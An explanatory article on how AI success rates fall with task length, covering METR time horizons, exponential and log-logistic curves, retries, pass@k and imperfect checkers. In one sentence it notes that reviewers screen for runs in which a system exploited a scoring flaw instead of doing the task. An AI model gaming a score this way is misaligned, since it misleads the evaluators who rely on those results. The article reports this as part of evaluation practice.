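# How the structure of tasks shapes AI success rates across difficulty, and what this means for forecasting automation

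## Success curves and how they are measured

An AI system's success curve plots the probability that the system completes a task against the task's difficulty. Difficulty usually means human time, the time a skilled person needs for the same task. For example, a system might complete nearly all five-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few tasks that take two working days. Its success curve would start high for short tasks and fall toward zero as tasks get longer.

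Forecasts of automation rely heavily on success curves, and mostly on one number from them, the time a task takes a human when the AI success rate is 50%. How steeply the success rate falls around that point gets less attention, although it matters a great deal to anyone who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred. The steepness depends partly on whether every part of a task has to succeed or one success among several attempts is enough.

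### Two scales for difficulty

A system's percentage score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) depends on the mix of tasks. Adding easy tasks raises the score even if the system stays the same. To draw a success curve, researchers have to place every task on a common scale of difficulty, and they use two such scales.

Human time is the more familiar measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The unit is easy to understand. It is also measured independently of AI results, so a researcher can work out one system's success curve without knowing how any other system did.

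Researchers can instead infer a latent difficulty from which systems solve which tasks, without timing people. Item-response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, jointly estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every system, and makes the chance of success depend on the gap between the two. The resulting scale has no unit. Shifting or stretching it leaves the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty of 1.7 means nothing on its own.

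On software tasks, latent difficulty and human time agree fairly well. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated latent difficulties for METR's tasks and compared them with the human times. Latent difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a curve instead of a straight line and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks in METR's suite are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line can still fit with an R² of 0.81 over tasks that run from seconds to many hours,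 even if the relation is nearly flat in the middle.

Outside software, the time a task takes people predicts AI success less well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark on which agents operate a computer as a person would, groups tasks by how long a skilled user needs. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that people found easy, because those tasks still made heavy demands on perception and interaction. A success curve therefore depends on the kind of task as well as the system.

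### METR's procedure

The best-documented measurements use Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR released in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the founding paper, in 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take a person seconds, 157 are longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five are research-engineering projects of about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues give some examples:

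- picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds)
- fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to infer the rules from (56 minutes)
- speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor (8 hours)

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts, with bonuses for success and for speed. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This average suits human times because they are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale; an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. The exceptions are the very short tasks, which METR's own staff did with a special timing tool, and the research-engineering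 projects, which METR simply rates at eight hours.

The people whose times define a task's length know little about the particular project. When METR gave five issues from one of its own code repositories to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers, and AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a newcomer two hours, and someone who works with the code every day might finish it in a few minutes.

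When nobody attempted a task or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. These tend to be the longer tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured human times.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of individual human attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which overstates the horizons of the strongest systems. One rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of the leading systems of early 2026 by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. Labels can also be too short, because METR counts only successful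 attempts. People often fail long tasks more than half the time, so the recorded times may come from those who were unusually fast or lucky. It is unclear which error is larger.

Each AI system then typically attempts each task eight times (METR now describes its routine as six attempts), with tools for running code and commands. A program scores the result, and each run is counted as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour projects, that mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the system exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

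METR has since published newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the earlier 228 tasks.

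### The formula, and how to read a horizon off it

For each system METR fits a log-logistic curve to the passes and fails:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for every system. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve is a falling S. The slope β determines how quickly the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, fall as human time increases. Doubling the human time halves the odds if β is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if β is 2.

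A time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate. Set success equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5, the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h whatever the slope. For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For p = 0.99, the bracket is 1/99. The table shows the resulting horizons for three hypothetical systems that share a 50% horizon of two hours.

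| β | Success on 5-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 26% | 7.5 minutes | under 1 second |
| 1 | 96% | 11% | 30 minutes | 73 seconds |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.5% | 1 hour | 12 minutes |

The middle row is the system from the opening example. All three systems have the same 50% horizon, but one would be useless for work that needs 99% reliability, while another might be usable for short jobs. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1 in this formula.

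METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving each task from a large family less weight so that twenty near-copies don't dominate the fit. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR chose the log-logistic form largely for simplicity, and some rival formulas predict the data about as well.

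To estimate uncertainty, METR resamples task families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was estimated at 320 minutes on the 228 tasks, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

Horizons at higher success rates rest on even thinner evidence. Only two parameters set the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If a new model does better on very long tasks but no better on short ones, the fitted slope becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, by one of the founding paper's main authors, acknowledges this and recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to support it.

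The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero under this method. Any 99% figure from the present data, including those in the table, is therefore extrapolated using the formula rather than measured.

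### What a time horizon is not

According to the same note, a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, though it is often misread as how long an AI system can work unattended. AI agents that complete such a task are typically several times faster than a person, and running an agent all night on an easy problem would not lengthen its horizon.

A system also fails some tasks shorter than its horizon. With β = 1, a system with a two-hour horizon fails one in five half-hour tasks. METR points out that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because although a person may need to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

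A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the system always solves half of them and never the rest, or that it solves each one half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the truth is somewhere in between.

A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. When METR used its method on visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the AI systems were poor at recognizing what was on the screen.

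### Conjunctive and disjunctive tasks

Human time is the only thing about a task that enters METR's formula. Two tasks of equal length can still be built very differently.

A conjunctive task succeeds only if all of its parts succeed. On a journey with three connecting trains, for example, you arrive on time only if you catch all three. A disjunctive task succeeds if at least one of several attempts or routes does, as when you try the keys on a ring until one opens the door. Much real work mixes the two. A programmer may have to get five components working, with several possible ways to build each.

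A long task is not necessarily conjunctive. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. For long tasks, it looks for work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Most tasks in the suite are still not strictly conjunctive, because an agent that makes a mistake can usually go back and try again. Kwa and colleagues list as a limitation that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake. The measured curves come mainly from tasks that allow such recovery, so agents may succeed at a different rate on tasks that take humans just as long but where one mistake is final.

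## Tasks in which every part must succeed

Suppose a conjunctive task has n parts and an AI system succeeds at each part with probability q. If the parts are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at any other, the probabilities multiply. The system gets through two parts with probability q × q, three with q × q × q, and the whole task with

success = q^n

A system that gets each part right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 parts only 37% of the time. A system that gets each part right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. The two systems would score almost the same on a test of single parts.

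| Success per part (q) | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts | Number of parts at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is the value of n at which q^n = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 / ln q. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Halving the error rate per part roughly doubles the number of parts a system can get through. To keep doubling that number, a system at 99% would have to reach 99.5%, then 99.75%, then about 99.87%. Gains that small look like stagnation on a benchmark of short questions.

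Independence is a strong assumption, but part of the formula holds without it. The chance of completing the whole task is still the chance of completing the first part, times the chance of completing the second given success on the first, times the chance of completing the third given success on the first two, and so on. Independence adds only that earlier successes don't change the later chances. What happens after the first mistake doesn't matter, because a task in which every part must succeed has already failed.

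### Unequal parts and the half-life

The parts of real tasks are rarely equally hard. If their success probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the whole task succeeds with the product of them all, which we can also write as

success = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)), where λᵢ = −ln qᵢ

Each λ is the hazard of one part. For a reliable part, the hazard nearly equals the chance of failure, so a part that fails 1% of the time has a hazard of 0.01005. The task's success rate depends only on the sum of the hazards, however they are spread across the parts. A single part with a 90% success rate lowers the task's success rate as much as about ten and a half parts with 99% success rates. A task with 99 parts that never fail and one that fails half the time has a 50% success rate, and so does a task with 69 parts at 99%. Improving the one unreliable part would fix the first task, but improving any one part of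 the second would barely help.

To get from parts to human time, suppose that every minute of human time carries the same hazard λ. Take λ = 0.01 and a one-hour task. Six pieces of ten minutes, each with a 10% chance of failure, give 0.9^6 = 53.1%. Sixty pieces with a 1% chance give 54.7%, and 600 pieces with a 0.1% chance give 54.86%. As the pieces shrink, the result approaches e^(−0.6) = 54.88%. In general,

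success = e^(−λt)

The success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The half-life is h = ln 2 / λ, or 69 minutes in the example, and the formula becomes success = 2^(−t/h). The success rate is 50% when t = h, so the half-life is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64% and 50% becomes 25%. The process is also memoryless, meaning that an agent that has worked on a task for three hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

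An exponential curve has one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. If the 50% horizon is h, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

For a 50% horizon of two hours, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of 104 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives 30 minutes and 73 seconds. The two curves differ much more on long tasks. For a 16-hour task, the exponential curve predicts a 0.4% success rate, compared with 11% for the log-logistic.

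### Ord's argument

In 2025, a philosopher's question about METR's results made the exponential curve a serious candidate. The question was why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025) answered in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a system with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

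Ord compared an exponential curve with the log-logistic curve that Kwa and colleagues had plotted for each of six agents' success rates. The exponential fit better for some agents and worse for others, and he judged it about as good overall. Apart from how well it fit, he considered it more plausible because it is the simplest survival curve, with one parameter instead of the log-logistic's two.

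The exponential curve can also be tested, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, the estimated 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. The ratio for the 99% horizon remains an extrapolation. Ord also used the ratios to estimate how many years more reliable systems would take to arrive, which requires a further assumption about how fast horizons grow.

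The model's predicted success rate doesn't depend on how a task is divided. It is the same for an hour's work whether that hour is treated as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

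That inference is less well supported than the curve itself. Most of METR's tasks let an agent recover from a mistake, so the hazard in this suite has to be the chance of making a mistake that the agent never repairs, rather than the chance of making any mistake. An agent that makes many mistakes and fixes most of them could therefore have the same half-life as one that makes few and fixes none.

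People seem to follow a different curve. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord gives 6.25%, but he mistakenly halves the success rate with each doubling of the time, whereas his model squares it. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. Their slower decline may also be an artefact of averaging over people of different ability, since a mixture of exponential curves declines more slowly than a single exponential.

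The same averaging could affect the AI curves if some tasks are harder per minute than others, as he notes in a footnote. He also cautions that he did not formally compare the two curves, that he claims only a roughly constant hazard, and that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold on other kinds of tasks. In 2026 he changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes and disputes the passage in which he says this.

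Zhao points out that METR never observes the same task at two lengths, a problem that curve-fitting cannot fix. Reading a hazard rate off the curve therefore requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for longer, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Experiments that score errors step by step, or make the same task longer, avoid the problem. Zhao names three such experiments, by Serval (2026), Sinha and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues.

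### Do errors stay constant when a task gets longer?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. They gave language models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 15 and "river" for −40, the correct answers are 15 and then −25. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the researchers can make it any length.

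Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B did best overall, but its chance of having made no mistake so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on.

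Models might get worse because the conversation gets longer, or because they see their own earlier mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone does some harm. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

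Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Like the smaller models, they got worse when it did contain errors.

Self-conditioning doesn't make strictly conjunctive tasks harder, because the mistakes it adds come after a first mistake, when the task has already failed. But it makes errors cluster in the same runs, so multiplying average step accuracies underestimates the success rate. Suppose a model fails the first of two steps 10% of the time, and fails the second 10% of the time after a success but 50% after a failure. Its average accuracy on the second step is 86%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.9 × 0.86 = 77%. The true chance of getting both right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The success curve for strictly conjunctive tasks steepens only if step accuracy declines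 even without earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning lowers success on tasks where the agent could still have recovered from its first mistake.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns from the conversation also helped models that weren't trained to reason before answering. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the space available for the conversation and partly because the models made mistakes in them.

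Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. When models used written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Applied to these 2025 models, the product rule implies about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This test may not stay informative, since a model could in principle learn to add all the numbers at once instead of one after another.

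For the same total number of additions, a model's accuracy also depended on how many the researchers put in each turn, and the best number differed between models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did well with very few or very many additions per turn and badly in between. With a constant hazard per step, the number of additions per turn should not affect accuracy.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside the laboratory task, the team read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar, such as an agent making the same mistake repeatedly. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct on such tasks is a matter of judgement.

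### Curves steeper than exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the exponential curve directly. They gave five models three kinds of repetitive task and varied the length:

- replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet
- adding two whole numbers with a given number of digits
- multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that combine position by position under fixed rules, while keeping track of one overall factor

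The models had no calculators or other tools, and an answer counted only if all of it was right. The researchers tested most lengths with about 100 problems, ten to a prompt. The table shows the length at which success fell to 50%, and its figures for the letter task are for an alphabet of 13 letters.

| Model | Letters replaced | Digits added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not reported |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
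| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Hou and colleagues had 19 success curves, each for a different combination of model, task and variant, and the exponential law failed on all of them. Success stayed high for short problems and then dropped faster than a constant error rate allows. On an exponential curve, the gap between the lengths at which success is 80% and 20% is exactly twice the length at which it is 50%. The measured gaps were between 0.61 and 1.55 times that length.

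The data don't single out a replacement. Hou and colleagues tried four formulas with two adjustable numbers each, and all four described the results about equally well. The one that came out best most often, on 14 of the 19 curves, is known as the Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(n/s)^κ)

Here n is the length of the problem and s sets the scale. The formula gives the exponential curve when κ = 1 and a steeper fall when κ is above 1, as in these experiments.

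Hou and colleagues interpret the steep fall as a sign that errors at different positions influence one another, and they built a statistical physics model based on this idea. Their model produces a similar drop, but only because they assume that each position's influence on the others stays equally strong regardless of string length. They call the mechanism an open question. The errors could instead be independent, with the language model slightly less accurate at every letter when the string is long, which would be a simpler explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how often the whole answer is right. A shortage of space is unlikely to be the main cause, because success collapsed at string lengths between 7 and 344, and the language models can handle texts of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments they read and write) or more.

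Splitting up problems is another way to test whether the error rate is constant. If it is, cutting a problem in half doesn't help, because if each half succeeds with probability q^(n/2), both succeed with probability q^n. Hou and colleagues had models divide the Pauli problems into pieces, solve each in a separate prompt and combine the results. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little when the overall factor also had to be right. Splitting adds the step of combining the results, which can fail too. Even when all of its pieces were correct, Flash combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

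METR's curves deviate from the exponential in the opposite direction. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 falls from 80% to 20% success over a span of 3.75 times the 50% horizon, nearly twice the span for an exponential curve. Success therefore falls more steeply than a constant hazard predicts when one simple task is lengthened, but more gently across many different tasks. These results are compatible because METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long, and most of them allow an agent to repair its mistakes, whereas a wrong letter in the experiments that lengthen one task cannot be corrected.

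### When the parts are not independent

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports a higher success rate on long chains than the product rule predicts, even though the parts are fixed. It tests agents on workflows made of requests to other software, and includes the same segments both as separate tasks and joined into chains, so the separate results can be used to predict the chain results. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on their own. If success on each segment were independent, it would pass 0.949^20, or about 35%, of chains with 20 segments, but it passed 72.7%. For chains of two segments, across models, the predicted rate was 84.3% and the actual rate was 84.4%.

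Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A chain passes if the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later steps depend on are all correct, so a harmless mistake in the middle may not affect the score. *APIFlow-Bench* also attributes the result to correlation within a session, since a model that handles the early segments of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too. If the correlation were perfect, 5.1% of runs would fail at every segment and the rest at none, so the chain would succeed 94.9% of the time regardless of its length. The true structure must lie between perfect correlation and full independence, but the selective scoring makes it hard to say where.

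Using the product rule also requires deciding what counts as a part. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its own workspace. Setting n = 98 would treat every harmless look at a file as a chance to fail. Repeated failures can also stretch a task from 20 operations to 80, so a long run may be a result of errors as well as a cause.

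A tester can also count too many steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a model may have memorized an answer and skip the steps that the tester counted. Measuring a task by how long it takes a human avoids counting steps, but it assumes that each minute carries about the same risk of failure.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests models on step-by-step arithmetic in which the number of steps is set in advance. The accuracy of the models' first answers differed by about 43% on average between 5-step and 95-step procedures. The models hardly ever corrected a wrong first answer.

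### A chain with 32 steps

Most of these experiments use artificial tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more realistic test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each attempt completes as well as whether it finishes. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the exercise before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

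Suppose a task has 32 equally hard steps in a fixed order, and an attempt ends at the first step the model can't complete. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate.

The average number of steps completed gives a rough check on whether the steps are equally hard. If each step had a 96.3% success rate, an attempt would complete about 18 steps on average, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies that about one attempt in five should finish if the steps are equally hard. None of its ten attempts did, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The later steps may be harder, but ten attempts per model are too few to rule out equal difficulty.

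All 32 steps have to succeed, but a model may be able to try each of them many times, so the 96.3% should not be read as its chance of getting a step right at the first try. The exercise has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed try does little more than use up part of the model's budget of 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit, and expects a larger budget to help.

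## Tasks in which one success is enough

In AISI's simulated attack a failed try costs little, so a model can try a step again until something works. A step like that is a small disjunctive task, which fails only if every attempt fails. The product rule therefore applies to the failures. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and m independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one succeeds is

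success = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the task succeeds 87% of the time. Ten attempts give an 18% chance of success, and a 99% chance takes 228 attempts. A 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 35 when p is 2% and 693 when p is 0.1%. A low success rate per step makes a long conjunctive task almost certain to fail, but when one success is enough, more attempts can make up for a low rate, provided that a failed attempt does no lasting harm, as sending an email to the wrong person can.

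Researchers call the chance of at least one success in m runs pass@m, or more often pass@k. To estimate it, they run a system N times on a task, count the c correct runs, and work out how likely a random choice of m runs is to include a correct one:

pass@m = 1 − (ways to choose m of the N − c failed runs) / (ways to choose m of all N runs)

Suppose two of eight runs succeed. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight, and 15 of them contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed 25% into the first formula would give 68%, and on average that shortcut underestimates pass@4.

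### More attempts or more routes

A task can be disjunctive because a system can retry one approach, or because several approaches lead to the goal. If you are locked out, you can keep jiggling the key in the front door or try the back door, but jiggling won't help if you have the wrong key.

For different routes, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with a separate success rate for each. Suppose there are two ways to prove a theorem. Each independently has a 50% chance of being workable, and each attempt along a workable route has a 20% chance of success. Ten attempts along one route have a 45% chance of producing a proof, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. Splitting the ten attempts evenly between the two routes raises the chance to 56% and the limit to 75%.

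### Someone has to recognize the success

When you try the keys on a ring, you know at once which one turns the lock, but if you have a hundred different answers to a mathematics problem, one of them may be right without your knowing which.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right, from precision, how often one can pick out the right answer. On math word problems, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing a final answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so a user would have received the right answer to only about two in five problems,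 even though the model almost always generated it.

Many checkers are better than a majority vote but still make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% |
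| 2% | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

With p = 0.1% and f = 1%, 100,000 attempts produce about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones that the checker accepts. More attempts at the same task don't improve this ratio. If the user stops at the first accepted answer, the probability that it is right is the one in the table, however many attempts it took. With p = 2% and f = 5%, a hundred attempts almost always yield an accepted answer, but it is right only 29% of the time. With a perfect checker, they would yield a right answer 87% of the time. Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because a later attempt can still succeed.

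Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this on short programming exercises in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted a program if it passed the tests that came with the exercise, then used a much more thorough set of tests to find out which accepted programs really worked. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those accepted. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

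Stroebl and colleagues then counted each working program as a gain of 1 and each wrongly accepted one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computing cost nothing. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts because the easy tasks drop out first. Suppose half the tasks have p = 90%, half have p = 1%, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. About 6% of the answers it accepts on the first attempt are wrong. Later attempts go almost entirely to the hard half, where 83% of accepted answers are wrong. In the actual comparison, the share of false acceptances rose steeply for one large Llama model and gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not say why. These models are now old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to newer ones too.

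Unsolved mathematics problems show what happens when right answers are rare. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 open problems from the collection that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. An AI checker that read the proofs in ordinary language flagged 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

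- 137 were fundamentally flawed
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading or a faulty wording of the problem
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question

If every answer the checker rejected was wrong, it accepted about 22% of the wrong answers. That was enough for wrong answers to outnumber correct ones two to one among the answers it accepted.

Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) had a similar bottleneck in *Bolzano*. Their system worked on about 3,800 open problems and flagged 485 answers as promising. They estimate, partly from further AI assessments, that 214 of these are solutions. For problems from one leading computer science conference, they counted only solutions confirmed by the original papers' authors, which came to 4 of the 41 flagged answers. The 37 unconfirmed answers may include more solutions.

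Mathematicians can avoid most of these errors by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects false positives with Lean to be "exceedingly rare". But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found that their agent had "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in 2003, because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis.

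A formal proof can also take far more work than an ordinary one. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. An agent may therefore find the right argument but run out of money before it has a proof that Lean accepts.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Runs of the same model share its training, and usually its tools and instructions. A gap in knowledge that makes the first run fail will probably make the hundredth fail too. Even if the attempts at any one task are independent, the chance of success per attempt, p, differs between tasks, so each failure is evidence that the task is a hard one.

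In every row of the next table, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average. The rows differ only in how the success rate varies from task to task.

| Success rates of the individual tasks | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every task | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 4% | 18% | 76% | 97.5% |
| Between 0 and 10%, bunched near 0 | 16% | 49% | 71% |
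| 10% for a fifth of tasks, 0 for the rest | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% for one task in 50, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When a system always or never solves a task, retrying adds nothing. METR's tasks lie between the first row and the last. A database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of one to two percent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. That is close to the 2% in the first example, but the successes clustered on the easier problems, so a hundred attempts at each problem would probably solve far fewer than 87% of them.

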